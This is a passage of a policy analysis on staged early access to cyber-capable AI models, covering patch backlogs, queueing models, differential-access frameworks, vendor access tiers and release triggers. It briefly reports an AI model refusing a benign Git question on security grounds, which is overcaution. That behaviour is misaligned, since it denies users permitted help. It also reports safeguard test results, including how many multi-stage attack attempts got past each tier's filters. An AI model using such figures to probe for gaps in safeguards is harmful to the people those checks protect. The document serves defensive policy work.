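Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of withholding an AI model. They tried different values in an invented case and chose 0.05 from the range in which the best window was neither zero nor the whole 48 rounds. When their model favors an intermediate window, that is therefore partly because of how they chose the cost. For Mythos Preview, some early access was better than immediate release at every cost they examined, so the assumed cost affects the length of the window more than whether to have one.

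The weekly cost of delay, c, is easier to judge in money. The game's unit of damage is one flaw under attack for a week with no machine patched. If that does $200 million of harm, a c of 0.05 means each week of delay costs $10 million. If a week of delay instead costs $100 million, c is 0.5. A 24-week window would then cost 12 units and gain only 3.48, so the lab would do better to release the AI model at once.

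The best length for the window also depends on whose losses are counted. During the window, the lab loses sales, and honest programmers and researchers go without a better tool. Landolt and colleagues point out that a lab weighs its own cost of delay, so it may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

Two further assumptions affect the comparison in opposite directions. The attacker in the game wants only to do damage and uses any exploit that works, while real attackers use about 1 per cent of published flaws. Counting only 1 per cent of the damage would make almost no delay worthwhile. But the game includes only two flaws, and a real release involves far more. If an AI model makes 2,000 flaws findable and attackers use 1 per cent of them, the same weeks of delay cover 20 flaws that would cause damage.

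### Installation, rivals and leaks

In the game, users install a patch at a constant rate, and everyone has it after nine weeks. Patching in Qualys' 2025 records did not follow this pattern.

| Days after the patch (in Qualys' data, after the KEV listing) | Still open in the game | Still open in Qualys' records |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 63% |
| 21 | 67% | 33% |
| 63 | 0% | between 12% and 33% |
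| 90 | 0% | 12% |

The game overestimates how many machines are vulnerable in the first weeks and underestimates how many are vulnerable later. In the game, the average machine stays vulnerable for 31.5 days after the patch. Qualys' curve gives an average of roughly 50 days over the game's 48 weeks, and about half of that comes after day 63, when no machine in the game is still vulnerable.

Some of the difference comes from how Landolt and colleagues use Edgescan's figure. They treat its 63-day average as the time until the last machine has the patch. If machines were patched at a constant rate, an average of 63 days would mean that patching them all took 18 weeks. On the other hand, Edgescan's times include writing some of the patches, which the game already counts separately.

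More realistic installation would not necessarily justify a longer window, because machines that stay unpatched for a year add damage under every release plan.

The game leaves out rival labs, which would shorten the window. It assumes the attacker has nothing better than the previous AI model until the lab releases the new one, but comparable open-weight models arrive after about five months. If a rival model reaches attackers after R weeks, the defender benefits for only the smaller of W and R weeks, while the lab bears the burden of delay for all W weeks. A 24-week window starting on 7 April 2026 would have lasted until 22 September, about three weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. A 12-week window would have ended on 30 June, well before GLM-5.3 was available. A leak would have the same effect as an early rival model, and the game leaves out that risk too.

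Landolt and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their result as a strategy that benefits defenders rather than a precise duration. Most changes to the assumptions would alter the figures of 84 and 168 days but not the argument for giving defenders a head start.

### When thousands of flaws are waiting

When there are thousands of flaws, the waiting time depends mostly on how fast people can work through them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that AI is shifting the shortage from people who can find flaws to maintainers who can review and release fixes.

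Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes the list with a simple equation:

change in backlog per week = new findings − fixes

Maintainers can fix only as many flaws as they have time for. As in the earlier formula for a stock of flaws, the time to clear the backlog is its size divided by weekly fixes minus weekly findings, and the backlog never clears if findings keep pace with fixes. Faghani distinguishes the temporary surge of findings as AI uncovers flaws in old code from the steady supply that comes with new code. Maintainers can outlast a surge, but they have to keep up with the steady supply permanently.

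In autumn 2026, Anthropic's open-source reports were arriving much too fast, at more than 300 a week against about 24 known patches.

The following case starts from roughly the position in November. It assumes that there are 4,500 unpatched reports, that all of them need a fix, and that maintainers together fix 28 a week and can work on any project. The last two columns show the results if maintainers always fix the most serious flaws first and 15 or 50 per cent of all reports are serious.

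| New reports a week | Whole list cleared | Serious flaws cleared (15%) | Serious flaws cleared (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161 weeks | 24 weeks | 80 weeks |
| 50 | never | 33 weeks | 750 weeks |
| 325 | never | never | never |

With 50 new reports a week, the whole list grows by 22 a week, but the serious 15 per cent are under control in less than eight months. Only seven or eight of each week's new reports are serious, so maintainers can also fix about 20 older serious ones a week.

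Sorting flaws by severity gets the serious ones fixed sooner without extra work, but it makes the others wait longer. If no new reports arrive and maintainers fix the flaws in random order, each flaw waits 80 weeks on average. If they start with the serious 15 per cent, those wait an average of 12 weeks and the rest wait 92.

Even the most favourable entry in the table is long for an access window. If maintainers take 24 weeks to fix the serious flaws and the last patches take another 13 to reach 88 per cent of machines, the total is 37 weeks. Open-weight models would catch up well before then. To fix the serious flaws in eight weeks, maintainers would have to fix about 84 a week, three times the assumed rate.

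### How well sorting works in practice

Sorting helps only if serious flaws are a small part of the list. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) found that 14.8 per cent of issues in a sample from Apache, a large family of open-source projects, were critical. Anthropic's reports contain a much higher share of serious flaws, about half by the maintainers' ratings and more than 90 per cent by Claude's. If maintainers sorted by Claude's ratings, almost all the flaws would be in the top group.

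Ratings can also get worse as the list grows, because the people who assign them are overloaded. Faghani models the quality of sorting as

quality = 1 / (1 + γ × (load − 1))

where load is the number of new findings divided by the number people can assess, and γ sets how badly overload affects them. The formula applies when load is above 1. With γ at 1 and three times as many findings as people can assess, quality falls to a third. The shape of the formula is an assumption, but it describes a real danger, that the most harmful flaws get lost among the others when sorting matters most.

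Stucke's records come from public issue trackers, which contain ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. In the main samples, from Apache and Mozilla, 94 to 100 per cent of new issues joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Stucke calculated that if the same people had taken the most severe issues first, critical issues would have waited 227 fewer days at Apache and 59 fewer days at Mozilla.

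Teams can also protect critical issues by setting aside enough working time for them. Critical issues at Apache stayed open for an average of 265 days, although half were closed within 17.

| Share of working time reserved for critical issues | Estimated average time open |
|---|---|
| 19.7% | 640 days |
| 25.4% | 137.5 days |
| 35.5% | 46.7 days |

These figures come from a standard queueing formula, not an experiment. A reserve of 19.7 per cent is larger than the critical share of 14.8 per cent, but it leaves the people working on critical issues busy 90 per cent of the time. They have almost no spare time to catch up when several long jobs arrive together. A developer who matches the number of reports exactly to what maintainers can fix in an average week will therefore cause long delays.

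The calculations for Apache also assume that anyone can fix any issue. When Stucke kept each project's issues with its own people and let them reserve a quarter of their time, they could handle only about half of the critical issues. Letting people with relevant experience help other projects hardly changed this share at Apache, but raised it from 13 to 98 per cent at Qt, which makes tools for building applications. Similarly, in the 4,500-report case, a few projects may have hundreds of reports while many have nothing to do, so the overall rate of 28 fixes a week is a poor guide to when the most overloaded project will finish.

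*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding and patching flaws as two separate limits, so adding patching capacity doesn't always solve the problem. In one of its scenarios, defenders patch fast enough, but attackers still get ahead because their number grows faster than the defenders' ability to find flaws.

### Whether capacity can grow

The rate of fixing can rise, and the Linux kernel is the best-documented example. In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) used AI models to analyse the kernel's public records. Developers fixed about 3,000 flaws with CVEs per year in 2024 and 2025, and 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026. The median time between writing a fix and accepting it hardly changed, rising from 4.8 days to 5.2.

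New contributors wrote many of the fixes. People who had not contributed to the kernel before wrote 258 fixes to older code in the last quarter of 2025 and 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026. Contributors declared the use of AI in nearly a third of all fixes to older code in that later quarter. If other projects could grow like this, the 28 fixes a week in the example would be far too low. But few projects have as many experienced reviewers as the kernel, and even there the checks did not fully keep up. The share of fixes to older code with a recorded test fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

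Beale counts finished fixes but not reports still waiting. The records show that developers were not running out of flaws to fix. By the third quarter of 2026, they were fixing flaws in code more than six months old at about three times the usual rate, and the increase was greatest in the oldest code.

Some fixes also need fixing later. Before 2026, each fix led to about 0.09 further fixes within five years. Beale estimates that if the higher rate of discovery lasts, this will rise to 0.17 and the total work will be about two and a half times what it was. A team that was busy 30 per cent of the time would then be busy 75 per cent of the time, and the average wait would be seven times as long.

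It is too early to say how far the rate of discovery will rise. Beale fitted three growth curves to the 2026 data. They fit about equally well, but they project that the rate for older code will be 5, 8 or 25 times its earlier level by the end of 2027. A developer who sets a window's length by dividing today's backlog by today's rate of fixing would get a very different answer under each curve.

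## Who should receive early access

How long early access needs to last depends on who receives it. Mozilla's developers can fix the flaws they find in Firefox, but a water company with the same model can only report the flaws it finds in the control software it bought. An AI developer choosing recipients therefore needs to know what each one could finish before attackers get similar models.

### Differential access

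The most detailed framework for this choice predates the 2026 programmes. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace it to their May 2025 report, which coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI's hacking capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

Under the framework, a developer rates each defender on criticality, which is how much the public or other organisations depend on it, and maturity, which is how securely and readily it could use a model. Three types of defender deserve priority.

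| Type | Criticality | Maturity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, large cloud companies, national cyber agencies |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many power, water and transport operators |
| Force multipliers | Low | High | Independent security researchers |

Keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors come first, and force multipliers second.

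The developer also chooses how tightly to control access. It can promote access to low-risk capabilities, encouraging as many people as possible to use them and perhaps publishing the model's weights. For riskier capabilities, it can manage access with identity checks and tiers. It should deny access by default only when a capability could give a small criminal group the power of a state. Even then, the framework recommends admitting a few defenders so that someone is prepared when a rival builds or steals something similar.

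To choose between these approaches, the developer scores the model's hacking skills in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score. The higher the score, the more mature a defender has to be to get access. Safeguards can lower the effective score, as they did for Fable 5. If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, restricting access achieves little, and the developer may do better to promote access instead.

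The defender's role determines which capability to offer. A model that is good at finding flaws is most useful to people who write software, while one that is good at noticing intruders suits a national emergency response team.

Organisations like water utilities are critical enough to rank near the top of the framework's list, but many would fail its minimum security and staffing standards for advanced capabilities. Its suggested remedies are to give them extra support or reach them through a service provider. The two ratings don't show which step delays a defender. A browser maker and a router maker can both be keystone defenders, although the browser maker's customers install updates within days and the router maker's take months.

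### What each recipient can finish in time

| Recipient | Slowest step | How much the model helps |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of self-updating software | Fixing | A lot |
| Makers of routers and servers | Installing, by their customers | A lot, if they start early |
| Open-source maintainers | Fixing, including checking reports | Only if it saves more work than it creates |
| Security firms | Fixing, which they leave to the code's owner | A lot, for blocking attacks before a patch exists |
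| Hospitals and utilities | Installing | A little |
| Governments | Installing | A little on their own systems, more as advisers |
| Small organisations | Installing | Hardly at all directly |

Software makers can use the model for every step they control. They soon find flaws faster than they can fix them, as Microsoft's long list of unfixed bugs showed, so the benefit depends on how many engineers they assign to fixing and testing.

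There is a stronger case for admitting router makers before browser makers, even though browser makers' fixes reach users sooner. Cisco's customers took a median of 232 days to patch one flaw in its routers and switches, so even a fix that Cisco released on the first day of early access would have reached less than half of those machines before open-weight models caught up. Each week that a router maker waits for access leaves its customers one week less to patch, and they already have too little time. The four flaws that attackers exploited most in 2024 were also all in devices at the edge of a network, according to Mandiant figures that Ee and Kraprayoon cite.

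A model that produces more findings can make things worse for open-source maintainers. The model is useful to them if it removes duplicates, tests whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, and drafts patches they can review quickly. Maintainers who run the model themselves can stop when they have enough findings, but they can't stop the reports that come from someone else's search.

Security firms usually can't patch their customers' software, but they can sometimes block an attack before it reaches the customer. Cloudflare, which filters traffic on its way to its customers' websites, uses OpenAI's models to rank flaws, propose patches and plan how to block attacks, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. One new filtering rule can protect thousands of sites whose owners never update their software. A rule is less reliable than a patch, because attackers may find a way to disguise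 the attack so that the filter misses it.

Hospitals and utilities mostly run software that others wrote. Their hardest problem is industrial control systems, which stay in use for decades. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that operators often can't switch these systems off to patch them, so known flaws can stay open for years. When Anthropic launched a programme for such operators, it conceded that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

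A model can still help operators list their equipment, find unsafe settings and decide what to patch first. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities free credits, access and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says teams used this support to check code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. It doesn't say how many fixes they made, so it shows that such work is possible but not how much a utility can do in a few months.

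Governments have the same difficulty with their own computers. They can also warn other organisations and coordinate repairs, which is a reason to admit civilian agencies early. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access in June. Intelligence agencies are a harder case because they can also use the vulnerabilities they find for spying.

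A small business with no technical staff would gain almost nothing from direct access. It benefits when its suppliers find flaws and install the fixes themselves, as Ghost's maintainers did for customers of their hosting service.

### A few suppliers or thousands of defenders

Anthropic first gave access to a few large suppliers. One fix from Apple or the Linux developers protects millions of people who never use the model, and a short list is easier to vet and monitor. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in credits. The 2025 framework had proposed nearly the same arrangement, a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders that included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation.

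By September 2026, OpenAI had verified 2,000 organisations and workspaces as defenders, about ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June. Most defensive work goes through Daybreak Blue, which uses OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised hacking models for more sensitive work.

A short list of suppliers and a broad group of verified defenders would find different flaws. A supplier can fix a mistake in Windows for everyone, but only someone with access to the affected systems can find the weak password on a hospital's cloud account or the hole in a program that a bank wrote for itself. Broad verification therefore reaches flaws that suppliers would miss, but it also creates many more accounts that could leak.

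Each company now uses both strategies. Anthropic added broad tiers in October, and OpenAI first releases its strongest models to a short list of customers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 5 November that GPT-6 Cyber would go first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. These customers face additional identity and account checks, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone asks for high-risk work.

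OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers have priority. Split equally among 2,000 organisations, the subsidy would come to $500,000 each. But it is mostly access to OpenAI's own products, so it probably costs the company much less than $1 billion, and organisations can't spend it on an engineer to install patches.

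Another option is to give people the model's results without the model, as Claude Security does. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly. Anthropic is also working to build Mythos 5 into its partners' security products in the same way. OpenAI's partner scheme is similar in that access doesn't pass from the security firm to its customer, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

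This suits hospitals and small organisations, which already buy security from such firms. It doesn't remove the risk, because a suggested patch reveals where the flaw is. Someone who submits a widely used open-source program as their own code could learn about flaws in every copy of it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced its two access programmes with three tiers, all of which include its strongest available models. Each successive tier has looser safeguards and stricter entry requirements. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

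| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
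| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews new applicants for that tier with the US government. Most hospitals and utilities belong in Defense Access, and running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for more access.

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and attest that they use multi-factor login and replace the keys to their accounts every week. Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. They must provide evidence of their work, such as a testing accreditation or proof of an established security programme.

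Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports how Anthropic tested the safeguards for each level of access on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. The public model's safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 of 50 trials. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as it did without safeguards.

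Four of the 50 trials were not blocked, a rate of 8 per cent, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 19 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would need nine attempts for a better than even chance of getting at least one through. An attempt that gets through can still fail, and each blocked attempt gives Anthropic a reason to look at the account. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data for this purpose, with exemptions for some organisations.

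The result means that Anthropic relies almost entirely on vetting and monitoring people with Red Team Access to prevent misuse. It still blocks a few actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but an approved tester who turned criminal could use close to the model's full ability to carry out the attacks in this test.

The test also doesn't measure how often the safeguards block defenders' legitimate work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude in April about new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and getting a refusal on security grounds. That was one request to a public model with older safeguards. Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some wrongful blocks, and a company deciding between tiers would want to know how many.

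### Incumbents, foreigners and unpaid maintainers

Early access gives companies a commercial advantage as well as better security. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while smaller competitors did not have the model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies, although more than 40 other organisations also had access at launch.

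Leaving out the large suppliers would hurt their customers more than it helped their rivals, so a short lead with published entry criteria is the better remedy. The October tiers partly achieve this. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. A newer firm can qualify if it was recently credited with finding a flaw that has a CVE. Companies of any size still can't sell a product that lets customers prompt the model freely, which limits what newcomers can build.

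Defenders may also worry that the AI company will compete with them. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that their work would train a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Developers need records to catch misuse, but they could promise in the contract not to use them for anything else.

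Foreign defenders have a stronger complaint. Ee and Kraprayoon note that large US firms dominated the first Glasswing group, although important parts of the world's digital infrastructure are elsewhere. The June expansion added organisations in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). But OpenAI's subsidies start in the United States, and the US government helps decide who gets Anthropic's highest tier. The government's export-control directive in June also showed that foreigners could lose access overnight.

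A government can check a domestic company more easily than a foreign one, and some countries require companies to report flaws to the state. These are reasons to examine certain applicants closely, but they don't justify putting every foreign applicant last. If a volunteer in Germany maintains a program that American hospitals use, excluding that volunteer also delays the hospitals' patch. Anthropic accepts national identity cards from individual applicants, which suggests that at least some foreign maintainers can now get Defense Access.

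Maintainers without access may still receive findings from people who have it. Anthropic now makes its unreviewed scans opt-in, but maintainers can still receive unsolicited reports from other people using the same models. Anthropic caps its liability for the scanning service at $1,000, so a project has little recourse if a bad report or patch causes damage.

Funding for maintainers has mostly come as credits. Glasswing started with up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash for open-source organisations. A rough calculation suggests that the cash could cover the work on the 4,458 reports outstanding in November. If each took two hours to check and five to fix, the work would take about 31,000 hours, or $3.1 million at $100 an hour. The harder problem is finding people who know the code well enough to do it. Cash could pay a maintainer to leave another job for six months, while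 credits only help with tasks the model can do.

### Whether quick vetting is too weak

A two-day review will probably miss some dishonest applicants, because a criminal can have a valid passport and an organisation can attest to security controls it doesn't have. But Defense Access also relies on safeguards, which blocked most of the attacks in Anthropic's test. Looser vetting is acceptable where the safeguards are strong, and admitting the wrong applicant there would do less harm than in the red-team tier.

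Even with stricter entry checks, an employee of an honest company could misuse an account, or an outsider could steal one. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access and will stop allowing long-lived keys, which should make account theft rarer. Limiting the number of users also helps, but the highest tiers can still give powerful access to 75 or 25 people at each organisation. Removing access from people who no longer need it may reduce the risk more than asking applicants for another document.

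### Access for organisations without security staff

Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often can't use a model even when they have permission, because they have old systems, little money and few security specialists. Ee and Kraprayoon, who call these "trailing-edge" organisations, argue that developers have concentrated on managing access and should also promote it. They propose an effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

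Their plan starts by prioritizing energy, water, transport and communications, along with the software that many sectors share. Governments should consider how long a service would take to recover as well as how much harm its failure would do. A well-protected power grid might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

Someone then has to turn the model into a tool that fits the job. A hospital can't let an AI system experiment on the machines that keep patients alive, but it could use a system that engineers have tested on a digital twin, a simulated copy of its network. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals, and one of its teams is building such copies. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give security companies a reason to make them for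 customers with little money.

Finally, the tools have to reach people who can run them. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying for engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, which can't compete with banks for staff.

This describes well what operators lack, but providing much of it would take longer than an early-access window lasts. Ee and Kraprayoon assume that open-weight models trail by about eight months, and more recent evidence suggests about five. They also expect that training enough specialists could take years. The plan is still worthwhile, because the same hospitals will face stronger models later, but keeping the current model restricted until it is complete would be futile.

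Within a few months, working through organisations that operators already use is more realistic. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information with thousands of American public bodies, to train state and local defenders and help them coordinate repairs. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) describes Anthropic as moving beyond giving defenders its models. The company's new programme has 11 founding partners, including the industrial security firm Dragos and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation, and Anthropic (2026) promises on-site engineers. Constantin, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic hasn't said who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how the partners will test fixes without disrupting utilities. Testing is the harder problem for operators that can't switch off their equipment.

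### Admission in waves

A developer can give access to suppliers first, then operators, then the public. Suppliers go first because a hospital can't install a patch that its supplier hasn't written. Security firms belong in the first wave if they will block attacks on unpatched flaws. Operators need access before the public mainly so they can check their own settings and programs and install the patches that suppliers release.

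Each wave could open on a fixed date. Everyone could plan for it, and a developer couldn't quietly extend its favourite customers' lead. But the date wouldn't depend on suppliers' progress, and if they had fixed almost nothing by then, operators would have little to install.

The developer could instead wait until suppliers have patched a certain share of serious flaws. This measures patching directly, but it requires someone to report the figures. According to Todd, fewer than half of the Glasswing partners in Anthropic's survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so nobody could have used this trigger in 2026. A developer could make reporting a condition of access. Suppliers would still have a reason to patch slowly if finishing early meant that competitors got the model sooner, so the wave also needs a deadline.

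For admitting operators, the three triggers combine as

opening day = min(D, P, R)

where D is the latest date, P is the day suppliers reach the target share, and R is the day a comparable model without effective safeguards reaches attackers. Suppose that D is day 60. If suppliers reach the target on day 45, operators get access then. If the suppliers miss it, operators get access on day 60, and if a rival's weights appear on day 30, every vetted defender gets access at once.

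An unrestricted public release needs a different rule, because it helps attackers too. If few machines have the patches, that is a reason to keep waiting:

release day = min(max(D, P), R)

D is the earliest release date, and P is the day that enough machines have installed the patches. If D is day 90 and P is day 120, the release comes on day 120, unless a rival model arrives first. The target share of patched machines also has to be achievable. On Qualys' 2025 curve, about 9 per cent of instances stayed open indefinitely, so a target of 95 per cent would never have triggered a release. A release with strong safeguards can come earlier, since attackers gain less from it.

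The rival trigger is the hardest to set in advance. In June, Anthropic said that models as capable as Mythos Preview could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Three months later, the weights of GLM-5.3, which wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, were public. Even a schedule based on the six-month estimate would have kept some defenders waiting three months after attackers could download a similar model.

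Waiting for proof that a rival model is comparable also delays defenders' access. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 about three weeks before its weights became public, and Anthropic's researchers published their assessment nearly four weeks after. A developer could use those weeks to admit the remaining defenders if it acted on the announcement instead of waiting for the weights or the test results. If the rival model turns out to be weaker than expected, the developer will have admitted some vetted organisations early, and it can still withdraw their access.
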